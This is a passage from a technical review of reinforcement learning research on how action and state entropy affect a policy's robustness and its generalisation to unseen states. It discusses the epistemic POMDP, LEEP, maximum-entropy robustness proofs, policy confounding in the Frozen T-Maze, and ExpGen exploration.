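Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method earned up to five times the reward of a standard information bottleneck, was more robust, and generalised better to new tasks. These results support limiting the information a policy uses, but they do not show that higher action entropy helps. The method also encourages the agent to prefer predictable states, so it may leave more states unseen.

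## Proofs about random and deterministic policies in changed environments

Some proofs show that deterministic policies can fail badly in new environments, and that policies with the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail too. Others show that training with an entropy bonus protects a policy against certain changes to the environment. These results are compatible because they concern different changes and different measures of success.

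### How a fully observed task becomes partly unknown

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy in new zoos.

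The map shows where the otters are, so the robot has all the information it needs, but it does not know how to read unfamiliar maps. Ghosh and colleagues treat this lack of knowledge as a hidden part of the environment. After training, many environments are still consistent with the agent's experience, and each has some probability of being the real one. In their model, each test episode takes place in one of these environments, which is chosen at random and stays the same throughout. The agent sees its state but not which environment it is in.

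A decision problem with hidden information is a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part is something the agent does not know. They prove that a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, if the true environment is drawn from the prior used to calculate the probabilities. The best policy for new environments is therefore the best policy for a partly observed problem, even if the agent can see the full state in every environment.

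### A junction with two exits

Suppose an agent comes to an unfamiliar junction with two exits. One leads out and the other leads back to the junction, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The agent has no memory, so it uses the same action probabilities on every visit.

If the agent always goes left, it gets out at the first attempt half the time and goes round forever the other half. If it flips a fair coin, it gets out after two attempts on average, whichever exit is right. An agent that goes left with probability q needs

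$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{q}+\frac{1}{1-q}\right)$$

attempts on average. This is 5.6 attempts for a 90/10 policy and 50.5 for a 99/1 policy.

Randomness also helps when one exit is more likely to be right. Ghosh and colleagues show that, to minimise wrong attempts, a memoryless policy should choose each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. If the left exit has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the agent should go left 75 per cent of the time, which takes 1.6 attempts on average. Choosing by a fair coin takes 2 on average, as does going left 90 per cent of the time.

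Randomness helps only if the agent can try again. If the wrong exit ended the episode, the agent should always take the likelier one. Heavier discounting also reduces the advantage of randomness. If each wrong attempt gives a reward of -1, their formula implies that always taking the likelier exit is best once the agent is about 99 per cent sure of it with a discount factor of 0.9, or 80 per cent sure with a discount factor of 0.5.

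Researchers have long known that memoryless agents may need random policies. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) considered random policies as a way to act without estimating a hidden state. Sutton and Barto's corridor is another example. Ghosh and colleagues add that limited training can create the same need in a fully observable environment.

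### Why neither certainty nor constant noise is safe

Ghosh and colleagues prove several negative results by constructing sets of possible environments in which a certain kind of policy fails. These proofs show that such failures can happen, but not that they are common.

The simplest construction has two actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch" earns 1 per step in 99 per cent of the possible environments and loses 199 per step in the rest. Always switching is optimal with 99 per cent probability, yet it loses 1 per step on average. A policy that picks either action with equal probability loses only 0.5. Raising the penalty can make the average loss from always switching arbitrarily large. But this example does not show that randomness is better in general, because always staying is deterministic and does better than both.

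The best policy may even consist only of actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments, and the agent can either stay or take one of two risky actions. In the first environment, one risky action earns 1 and the other loses 2. In the second, these payoffs are swapped. Each risky action loses 0.5 on average, so the best memoryless policy always stays, although staying is not the best action in either environment.

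A third construction concerns policies that are somewhat random in every state. The agent moves down a tree, choosing left or right at each level. The reward is at the far left in one environment and at the far right in another, and the two environments are equally likely. If the agent ends up anywhere else, it returns to the top. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the top and then keeps going in the same direction. It can do this without memory because the agent's position in the tree shows which way it went.

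That policy needs two attempts on average, however deep the tree is. Another policy might also choose at random at the top but take the wrong branch 10 per cent of the time at every later level. It would need about 5 attempts on average for a path of 10 choices and about 350 for a path of 50. A uniform policy would need 1,024 attempts for a path of 10. A deterministic policy follows the same path every time, so in at least one of the two environments it never finds the reward.

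Ghosh and colleagues conclude that maximum-entropy training can fail arbitrarily badly because it adds randomness regardless of what the agent is uncertain about. Their proof covers policies whose entropy stays above a fixed minimum in every state. An entropy bonus does not impose such a minimum, so the proof applies most directly to policies with constant noise.

The bonus can also give exactly the right amount of randomness. Ghosh and colleagues take this result from *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine. In a one-step problem with a bonus of weight 1, the best policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^r$, where r is the option's reward. Under the square-root rule, this policy is right if each option's chance of being correct is proportional to $e^{2r}$. At a junction with two exits, one of which has a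 90 per cent chance of being correct, their rewards in training would have to differ by about 1.1. There is no reason to expect ordinary rewards to match the agent's uncertainty this way.

These results are compatible with low entropy in familiar states. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an ideal maze agent might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in mazes where it is less sure. And if a single policy is optimal in every environment that remains possible, the agent can follow it. But ordinary training does not reward randomness in unfamiliar states, so a policy is random there only by accident.

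### LEEP: randomness where policies disagree

Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It works as follows:

1. Draw several samples of the training levels, with replacement. The samples overlap, but each leaves some levels out.
2. Start a separate policy for each sample, and train it with PPO on that sample only.
3. In each state, combine the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.
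4. While training each policy, penalise it for diverging from the combined policy.
5. After training, use the combined policy.

Suppose three of four policies go left at a junction with probability 0.99 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.99. The highest probability any policy gives to each action is 0.99, so the combined policy is 50/50. If all four go left with probability 0.99, so does the combined policy. The policies are more likely to agree in states that all the samples cover, so the combined policy can be near-deterministic there and more random elsewhere.

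They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates game levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played levels from the full range. LEEP used four policies, and the comparison was with PPO, which already had an entropy bonus. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, gives the test returns after 25 million steps:

| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
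|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 6.53 ± 0.12 |
| Heist | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 3.73 ± 0.45 |
| Bigfish | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 4.16 ± 0.42 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 1.57 ± 0.3 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

The improvement is clear in Maze and likely in Heist. Ghosh and colleagues also report a significant improvement in Dodgeball, but this table shows almost none.

In Maze, PPO's test return fell during training on only 50 levels and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

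In further tests, training several policies without the penalty improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest. In Maze, the test return rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. However, each policy had the same number of updates, so larger ensembles also had more training in total.

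These results support the theory only indirectly, because they measure returns and not whether LEEP was more random in the right states. Ghosh and colleagues call the method a crude approximation to the epistemic POMDP. Distral, an earlier method for learning several tasks at once, also trains several policies with a penalty for disagreement. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, Distral sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve generalisation as LEEP did. Other ensemble methods use disagreement between policies to decide when to explore.

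### What memory changes

An agent with memory can go left at the junction first and, if that fails, go right, so it does not need to act at random. This takes 1.5 attempts on average when the exits are equally likely, compared with 2 for the best memoryless policy. If the left exit has a 90 per cent chance, it takes 1.1 attempts instead of 1.6. In the tree, the agent can try the far left and then the far right, which also takes 1.5 attempts on average at any depth.

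Each of these policies is deterministic given what the agent remembers. But across many episodes, the agent goes left at the first junction two thirds of the time and right one third of the time, so an observer who ignored its memory would measure 0.92 bits of action entropy there. Anyone measuring entropy therefore has to specify whether the "state" includes the agent's memory.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these strategies on a task with ten kinds of clothing. The agent sees an image and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, losing 1 point for each wrong guess, up to 20 guesses. An agent trained by Q-learning on 10,000 images repeated the same guess every time, so it lost 20 points whenever its first guess was wrong. Another agent guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and a third worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training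 images, but the Q-learning agent did worst on new ones.

Memory is not enough on its own, as the "PPO with memory" column shows. Rahme gave the policy a network that summarised the episode so far, but test returns did not improve. The network could identify the training level with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The observations in those levels already contained everything the policy needed, so training did not teach it to try one option after another. To learn that strategy, it would have to train on problems where trying several options increases returns.

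The case against determinism is therefore strongest for policies without memory. A near-deterministic policy with memory can adapt well to a new environment, but only if it has learned to change its behaviour after a failure.

### A guarantee for maximum-entropy training

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, consider the worst case instead of the average. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then, within a budget, changes the rewards or the dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states).

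For rewards, the budget ε limits

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(r(s_t,a')-\tilde r(s_t,a')\big)\right]\le \varepsilon,$$

where r is the original reward and $\tilde r$ the changed one. The adversary can raise rewards freely but can lower them only to a limited extent. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a policy's worst-case return is its expected return plus its total action entropy, which is the maximum-entropy objective with a bonus of weight 1. The equality is exact for a budget of zero. A larger budget lowers every policy's worst case by ε and does not change which policy is best.

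Their simplest example is a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Let ε be ln 2, or about 0.69, the smallest budget for which the allowed rewards include the original ones. The formula then gives the following results:

| Probability of the better action | Expected original reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
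| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Maximum-entropy training produces the policy that takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. Against this random policy, the adversary lowers the reward of the better action by 0.38 and raises the other by 0.62, so both actions earn 1.62. Against the deterministic policy, it lowers only the reward of the action that the policy always takes. The random policy earns 0.27 less than the deterministic policy under the original reward, but 0.31 more in the worst case.

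*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) contains the related general result that the policy maximising such an objective is also optimal for the adversary's reward. This holds in the example because the adversary makes the two actions equally good.

Researchers have disagreed about how the weight of the bonus affects this protection. Eysenbach and Levine find that a larger weight shrinks the set of rewards that the guarantee covers. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) find the opposite in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, where they penalise divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding entropy. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they favour the same policy, but the constant changes the budget. With Eysenbach and Levine's budget of zero, every allowed reward is higher than the original reward, and a larger weight moves the set further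 from the original. In Brekelmans and colleagues' version, the set includes the original reward and grows with the weight.

### Changes to the dynamics

The result for changed dynamics is a lower bound. It applies to episodes of T steps in which every reward is positive, and it requires training on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t)+H(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, and the entropy term favours states where the outcome of an action is already unpredictable. If the environment is equally noisy everywhere, that term is constant and has no effect. The bound is

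$$\log\,(\text{worst-case return})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \bar r+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right]+\log T-\varepsilon.$$

The published theorem omits the final ε, but the proof needs it. Without it, the theorem would guarantee a return of 2 in a one-step task where each of the two actions earns 1. With ε included, the bound still supports the paper's main conclusion that, for any fixed budget, maximum-entropy training on the pessimistic reward maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return. Each additional nat of action entropy over an episode allows one more nat of changes for the same guarantee.

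The budget limits how much less likely the changed environment can make the transitions that were possible in training. The limit applies to an average over the states that the policy visits in the *training* environment, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. But if a new wall blocks a move that was possible in a state the policy visits, the average is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Even a small shift in where actions lead can make it infinite. In an example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine note that the adversary has to make the dynamics noisier as well as shift them.

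The guarantee does not extend to arbitrary unseen states because the proof relies on how likely the episodes that the policy produces in the training environment are in the changed one. If those episodes remain likely enough, the policy still earns a good return from them. Episodes that pass through entirely new states add nothing to the bound. If a test begins in a state that training never reached, there may be no familiar episodes left, and the theorem gives no information about what the policy will do.

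### Why the results do not conflict

Eysenbach and Levine consider an adversary that makes limited changes to one known environment. Entropy helps because it spreads the policy's behaviour over several options, so the adversary does less damage by making one of them worse. Ghosh and colleagues consider an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in, where the environments can differ by any amount. They measure average return, and the best amount of randomness in each state depends on what the agent does not know there.

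A guarantee can also hold for a policy that performs badly. Suppose an agent has one attempt at a tree of 10 successive left-or-right choices, and earns a reward of 1 only if it goes left every time. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for the maximum-entropy objective reaches the reward only 0.27 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a uniform policy. Its return is robust to changes in the reward mainly because it is already close to zero. A smaller bonus would improve the return but weaken the guarantee.

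A weak guarantee also does not prove that a policy is brittle. For changes in dynamics, the theorem gives only a lower bound, so a policy with little entropy may do much better than the bound. In the example with "stay" and "switch", a policy that always stays has zero action entropy and earns the same return in every possible environment.

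## Experiments on game, maze and control agents

In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested deep Q-networks, which are neural networks trained by Q-learning, on the Atari maze game Amidar. The networks made poor decisions in states that differed only slightly from the ones they normally reached. Like other Q-learning policies, a deep Q-network has zero action entropy. But the experiment does not show that low entropy caused the failures, because the networks may also have had little training data from those states.

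*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) reviews several related problems. In Atari games that always start and respond the same way, a policy can score highly by memorising a sequence of actions. In simulated robotics tasks, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) found that well-trained agents performed poorly when started from states outside their own policy's usual range. Suau and colleagues propose a common explanation, which they call *policy confounding*.

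### How a policy creates misleading cues

The main example is a maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it observes a green or purple signal. It then has to cross to the right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its own location, but it observes the signal only at the start. Its input includes its last ten observations, so it can use the signal later.

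A trained agent goes up at the first step if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows a separate route to each goal. Once on a route, it doesn't need to remember the signal, because if it is on the upper route, the signal must have been green and it can continue to the green goal.

This habit works only while the agent stays on its route. In the test version of the maze, a patch of ice in the middle pushes the agent from the upper route to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that sees green and then slides onto the lower route heads for the purple goal.

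Although the ice is new, an agent in the original maze could have reached the states beyond it by switching routes. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory* generalisation. They compare it to an office robot that normally takes one corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to fetch photocopies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room on its way to the coffee machine and comes back with photocopies.

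Their formal definition compares what a policy observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the network uses. The policy confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\;\neq\;R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits. The "do" on the right means setting Φ(s) directly and considering every state that shares it, visited or not. Suppose Φ(s) is only the agent's location. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the policy goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

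Suau and colleagues prove that a policy has confounded the representation whenever it lets the agent ignore information that the full task requires. A policy can also make useless information look useful. If an agent always takes the same path, each time on the clock corresponds to one location, so the agent can choose its actions by the clock and ignore its location. It then fails as soon as something delays it.

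To see whether this happens in practice, they trained PPO agents in the original maze, in ten independent runs with different random seeds, and tested them on the ice throughout training. The return on the ice first rose along with the training return, then fell as the agents settled on their routes.

They also looked for the cause inside the policy by switching the colour of the signal in the agent's memory, leaving everything else the same, and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal had a strong effect at the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. This effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting point had grown. The agents had learned to use the signal at the final turn and later stopped using it there.

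### Separating varied data from random actions

PPO is on-policy, so its training data become less varied as the policy becomes deterministic. DQN instead stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on samples from it. When the buffer is full, new experience replaces the oldest.

Suau and colleagues compared PPO and DQN in the Frozen T-Maze and two other mazes. PPO's test performance declined in all three, while DQN remained optimal long after it had found the best route. The algorithms differ in many ways, and this comparison does not identify which difference caused the result. A second experiment changed only the size of DQN's replay buffer.

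The DQN agents began by acting entirely at random. The share of random actions fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps, and their action entropy was zero from then on. The agent with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps continued to solve the icy maze, but with a buffer of 10,000 its performance on the ice declined. By step 30,000, the smaller buffer no longer held any experience from the random phase.

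This is good evidence that the variety of the training data matters separately from action entropy. Both agents used the same algorithm and acted deterministically after the same point, but one kept its early experience for longer. The experiment doesn't show whether the more varied states or the more varied actions in the old data made the difference.

Random actions can also add variety to the states an agent sees. DQN with the small buffer could still solve the icy maze when it continued to take 10 per cent of its actions at random. When the experimenters replaced 20 per cent of the PPO agent's actions with random ones, its performance on the ice no longer declined. This randomness came from the environment, so the agent could see more states even if its policy stayed near-deterministic. The PPO agents that failed had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, which was evidently not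 enough to prevent this.

Random actions did not help in every maze. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end. It can't see whether it has the key, but in training it always has the key by the time it nears the door. The test starts it near the door without the key. Random actions did not solve this problem, probably because they seldom took an agent all the way to the door without passing the key.

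The third maze, Diversion, shows that this failure can occur without forgetting. The agent always sees its row and column, but its best path stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row. When a diversion sends it to the bottom row, it acts as though it were still in the top row.

These are deliberately simple mazes, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding affects realistic tasks.

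### Exploring in new levels

If narrow experience creates misleading cues, exploring more during training should help, as in the cross-shaped task of Weltevrede and colleagues. In *Uncertainty-Driven Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2022) used exploration during training to improve generalisation to unseen environments.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, 2023) instead trained a separate policy to explore, and used it when the agent was in a new level. They used Procgen, the benchmark on which Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP.

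The exploration policy ignores the game's reward. At each step it receives the reward

$$r_I(s_t)=\log\big\|s_t-s_t^{\,k\text{-NN}}\big\|,$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken image of the screen and $s_t^{\,k\text{-NN}}$ is the k-th most similar image from earlier in the same episode. They chose k = 2. The reward is high when the screen looks unlike anything the agent has seen in that episode, so the policy learns to seek high state entropy. It also has a memory, which lets it cover a maze systematically, without acting at random.

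With 200 training levels, exploration transferred to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. In Maze, the exploration score was 1.7 per cent lower on new levels than on training levels, whereas an ordinary policy's game score was 38.8 per cent lower. The corresponding drops were 8.5 and 27.5 per cent in Jumper, and 4.3 and 13.1 per cent in Miner. Each figure is an average over four seeds. A separate table in the paper gives larger drops for exploration in Maze, between 8 and 20 per cent depending on k, but these are still well below 38.8 per cent. The two policies maximise different scores, so the percentages show only how well each one maintains its own performance on new levels.

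Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the exploration policy generalises because it contains no information about the rewards in the training levels. A reward-seeking policy can memorise where the goal was in each level, but knowing the goal's location does not help a policy whose task is to visit the whole level.

The ExpGen algorithm combines the exploration policy with ten separately trained reward-seeking policies. If enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps to try to reach a state where enough of the ten agree. The random duration prevents the agent from going back and forth between two states forever.

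The most informative experiment changes what the agent does when the policies disagree. The scores below are averages over ten seeds in Maze, where reaching the goal earns 10 points.

| Agent | What it does when policies disagree | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | has only one policy | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble with random actions | acts at random | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | mixes the policies' actions | 9.4 | 6.6 |
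| ExpGen | follows the exploration policy | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Random actions have the highest possible action entropy, yet they gave less than a quarter of ExpGen's improvement over PPO. The exploration policy helped much more because it takes the agent to new parts of the maze. It also has memory and its own training, so it differs from random actions in more than how much of the maze it covers. Memory alone does not explain the result, because a reward-seeking PPO policy with memory scored only 5.4 on new levels.

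Giving a policy memory can make memorisation easier. In another test, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, so the agent could see only its own position. A policy with memory learned to solve 85 per cent of 128 training mazes, but on new mazes it did about as well as an untrained policy. It had apparently learned to recognise each training maze from its own movements.

ExpGen was more useful in games where the agent must find its way than in other games. Compared with PPO, it raised the score on new levels from 2.4 to 7.4 in Heist and from 5.8 to 6.7 in Jumper, but lowered it from 7.8 to 5.5 in Plunder. In BigFish it scored 6.0, while IDAAC, a method that trains agents to ignore irrelevant features, scored 18.5. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC gave strong results in most games. The number of policies that had to agree differed between games, which may make the results look better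 than a single setting would. Zisselman and colleagues point out that exploring a new environment can be dangerous if a wrong action causes lasting harm.

Wider exploration during training had a smaller effect. In one test, a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the game reward and the exploration reward. The best combination did better than PPO in new mazes but worse than ExpGen. This supports a distinction between using state coverage to learn from more states in training and using it to search effectively when the policy reaches a state it has not learned to handle.

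The experiments also partly test the effect of training length. Policies usually become more deterministic as they train, so a decline in performance late in training might come from overtraining, low entropy or narrow data. In the Frozen T-Maze, PPO got worse on the ice as training continued, but in Procgen's Maze, doubling the training from 25 to 50 million steps left its score on new levels almost unchanged (5.6 and 5.8). Longer training therefore does not always reduce performance in unseen states, although the Procgen comparison does not show how much action entropy fell in the second 25 million steps.

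### Rewarding varied states or varied actions

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) compared action entropy and state entropy more directly than ExpGen had. They trained agents with no entropy bonus, a bonus for action entropy, or a bonus for state entropy. For each bonus, they chose the largest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5 per cent. They then tested the agents in changed environments, with 25 seeds and 200 episodes per policy.

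The first environment was an empty 8 × 8 grid, in which the agent had to go from the top left to the bottom right. The test grids had a large wall, small scattered obstacles or a goal in a different place.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Large wall | The state-entropy agents succeeded much more often than the others |
| Scattered obstacles | Both bonuses helped, and the action-entropy agents did slightly better |
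| Moved goal | The action-entropy agents beat those with no bonus, and the state-entropy agents did better still |

The results fit a simple explanation. An agent with high action entropy tends to wander around one main route, which helps it get past a small obstacle but not a wall across the whole route. An agent with high state entropy learns to use several routes, so one may still be open. In a second task, where a robot arm had to push a puck to a target, a wall across the usual path again did less harm to the state-entropy agents.

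Ashlag and colleagues matched the agents on their performance in the original task, which makes the comparison fairer, but not on action entropy. The state-entropy agents also received some action-entropy bonus to stabilise training. The experiment shows that a state-entropy bonus adds protection against large obstacles, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of the two kinds of entropy.

A theorem in the same paper does separate them. As in Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee for maximum-entropy training, an adversary can change the rewards within a budget ε. If S is the number of states and α the weight of the state-entropy bonus, the policy's worst-case reward is

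$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha\big(H(d^{\pi})-\log S\big)-\varepsilon.$$

Suppose there are 64 states. A policy that visits them all equally has a state entropy of log 64, so the middle term is zero. A policy that divides its time equally among only eight loses another 2.08α in the worst case. The formula doesn't include action entropy, so a deterministic policy that visits all 64 states equally gets the full protection.

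Changes to the dynamics are harder to guard against. Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound for them, but also show that no entropy bonus can exactly measure the worst case. If every state and action gives the same reward, changing the dynamics has no effect on the return, but an entropy term still varies between policies. An exact measure therefore has to take the rewards into account.

They also prove that either kind of bonus can make rare bad outcomes much worse. For example, one action might always return 10, while another returns 9.99 on average but sometimes causes a huge loss. An ordinary policy takes the safe action, but one with an entropy bonus takes each about half the time because their averages are almost equal.

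State entropy also needs more data to estimate. In the puck task, agents that used only four episodes per estimate could be less robust than those with an action-entropy bonus. Using so few episodes hardly changed performance on the original task, so an experimenter would not notice the problem without testing the agents in a changed environment.

One reason is that the bonus may reward variety within an episode but not between episodes. In a small grid, the route that visits the most squares before reaching the goal gives the highest single-episode estimate of state entropy. A policy can maximise that estimate by taking this route every time, but it then has zero action entropy and no alternative if something blocks the route.

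### Entropy bonuses and noisy observations

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested a milder change. They trained PPO agents to control the Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, two chaotic systems in which small differences grow quickly. The agents trained with accurate observations and then had to act on observations with random noise.

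The experiment used five levels of entropy bonus, including zero, and ten training runs per level in each system. The measure of robustness was the relative increase in cost,

$$\frac{J_{\text{noisy}}-J_{\text{clean}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For example, if noise raised the cost from 100 to 120, the result would be 0.2. A moderate bonus made agents more robust in both systems. Robustness continued to improve at the highest levels in the Lorenz system but got worse again in the other system, particularly at the highest level.

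The bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the agents trained on the same objective for the remaining three quarters. The differences in their robustness therefore came from a lasting effect of the early bonus. The experiment does not show whether the final policies differed in action entropy, whether early exploration gave the agents better data, or whether the bonus led the networks to a different kind of solution.

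To look for evidence of the last possibility, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues multiplied together the norms, or sizes, of the weight matrices in the network that produces the average action. This product limits how much a change in the observation can change the action. If two layers have norms of 2 and 3, and the functions between them do not amplify differences, an observation error of 0.1 can change the action by at most 0.6.

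The product was generally smaller at the bonus levels that produced more robust agents. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, both the product and the effect of noise rose again at the highest level. A smoother policy is therefore a plausible reason for the robustness, but the evidence is a correlation across five bonus levels in two systems. Limiting the weights directly, without changing the bonus, would test this explanation better.

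Their other measure uses *Fisher information*, which describes how strongly small parameter changes alter the action probabilities. More robust agents tended to have lower values, but these are harder to interpret. For a Gaussian policy, the measure also rises when the standard deviation shrinks, even if the network that produces the mean stays the same. A low value can therefore reflect a smoother network, more random actions or both.

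The test also covers only part of the question about unseen states. Noise moves an observation a short distance from its true value, which gives a smooth policy an advantage. In the Frozen T-Maze, a smooth policy could still go to the wrong goal, because the agent needs information it has learned to ignore.

### Tasks that need precise actions

More action entropy can make a policy worse even in its training environment. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies tasks with states in which only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. An agent rewarded for entropy may avoid these states and move to ones that allow more varied actions, even though they lead to less reward.

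The simplest example has a continuous action between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative action leads to a "good" state and any other action leads to a "bad" state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose an action near zero.

Maximum-entropy training assigns a different value to each state. With an entropy weight of α, the value is

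$$V(s)=\alpha\ln\int \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,da.$$

With α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the good state has a value of about ln 0.2 + 0.99 = −0.62, because only a tenth of its actions are useful. The bad state has a value of about ln 2 − 0.99 = −0.30, because all its actions are equally good. The bad state therefore has the higher value, and the best unrestricted policy for this objective would go there about 58 per cent of the time.

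Zhang and colleagues trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm, and with PPO. SAC's Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the actions that lead to the bad state, while the PPO agent reached the good state. The result depends on α, the weight of the entropy bonus. By the same formula, the good state has the higher value whenever α is below about 0.86.

They also prove that, in any task with continuous actions, adding states can make the maximum-entropy policy follow any chosen behaviour, even the worst available, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The added states work like the two in the example, with the range of useful actions and the rewards set to produce the desired preference. The theorem doesn't show how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

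To look for it in more realistic tasks, they compared SAC and PPO with five seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadcopter with direct control of its four rotors, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall, and making a one-legged robot hop.

The vehicle task shows how SAC can fail. When the vehicle was about to leave the path, only a small range of steering and braking actions could bring it back. SAC's value estimates, which include future entropy, favoured an action that took it further from the path. A second network, trained on the same data without the entropy term, gave the highest values to actions that would have returned the vehicle to the path, one of which PPO had learned.

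Comparing SAC with PPO can't establish the cause, because they differ in more than their use of entropy. Modifying SAC gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained value estimates with and without the entropy term, and used those without it wherever the two differed greatly. This improved performance in both the vehicle and quadcopter tasks. The modified algorithm is useful for testing the explanation but impractical for larger problems, where comparing the estimates across all actions becomes too difficult.

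The entropy term can lead an agent to choose actions that look poor by the ordinary estimates, which can help or mislead it. In the hopping task, it led SAC to lean forward, which looked like a poor move at that stage of training but eventually led to a better way of hopping. In the wall task, PPO got stuck on a poor route, while SAC found its way around the wall.

These results show that good performance can require low entropy, so raising entropy everywhere is not a safe remedy for brittleness. But they all concern learning in the training environment, so they don't show that a precise, low-entropy policy will do well in unseen states.

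### Entropy as a warning of unfamiliar states

If training lowers entropy only in familiar states, high entropy could indicate that an agent has reached an unfamiliar one. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this in 2020 by using a trained policy's entropy to score how unfamiliar a state was. The score was competitive with established detection methods in automatically generated environments. This shows that a policy that is near-deterministic in training can remain uncertain elsewhere.

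The method fails when a policy assigns high probability to a wrong action. ReLU networks can do this on inputs far from their training data, and policy confounding can cause the same problem close to the training data.

The Frozen T-Maze provides an example. Late in training, changing the remembered signal no longer affected the agent's action probabilities at the final turn. If the probabilities are the same, so is their entropy. An entropy score therefore cannot reveal that the agent's location and the signal no longer match. (This follows from the measurements by Suau and colleagues, who did not test entropy as a detector. A real slide on the ice also changes the locations in the agent's memory, which could affect the score.)

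Disagreement between several policies can reveal some cases that the entropy of a single policy does not. In Maze, ExpGen required six of its ten policies to agree, so an even split between confident policies would usually trigger exploration.

Disagreement is also an incomplete solution. If all ten policies have learned the same misleading cue, they will agree on the wrong action. Exploring whenever they disagree can also be unhelpful. In five of the sixteen Procgen games, Zisselman and colleagues chose to require only one policy to support an action, so disagreement effectively no longer triggered exploration.

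## Experiments that change the starting point or the training history

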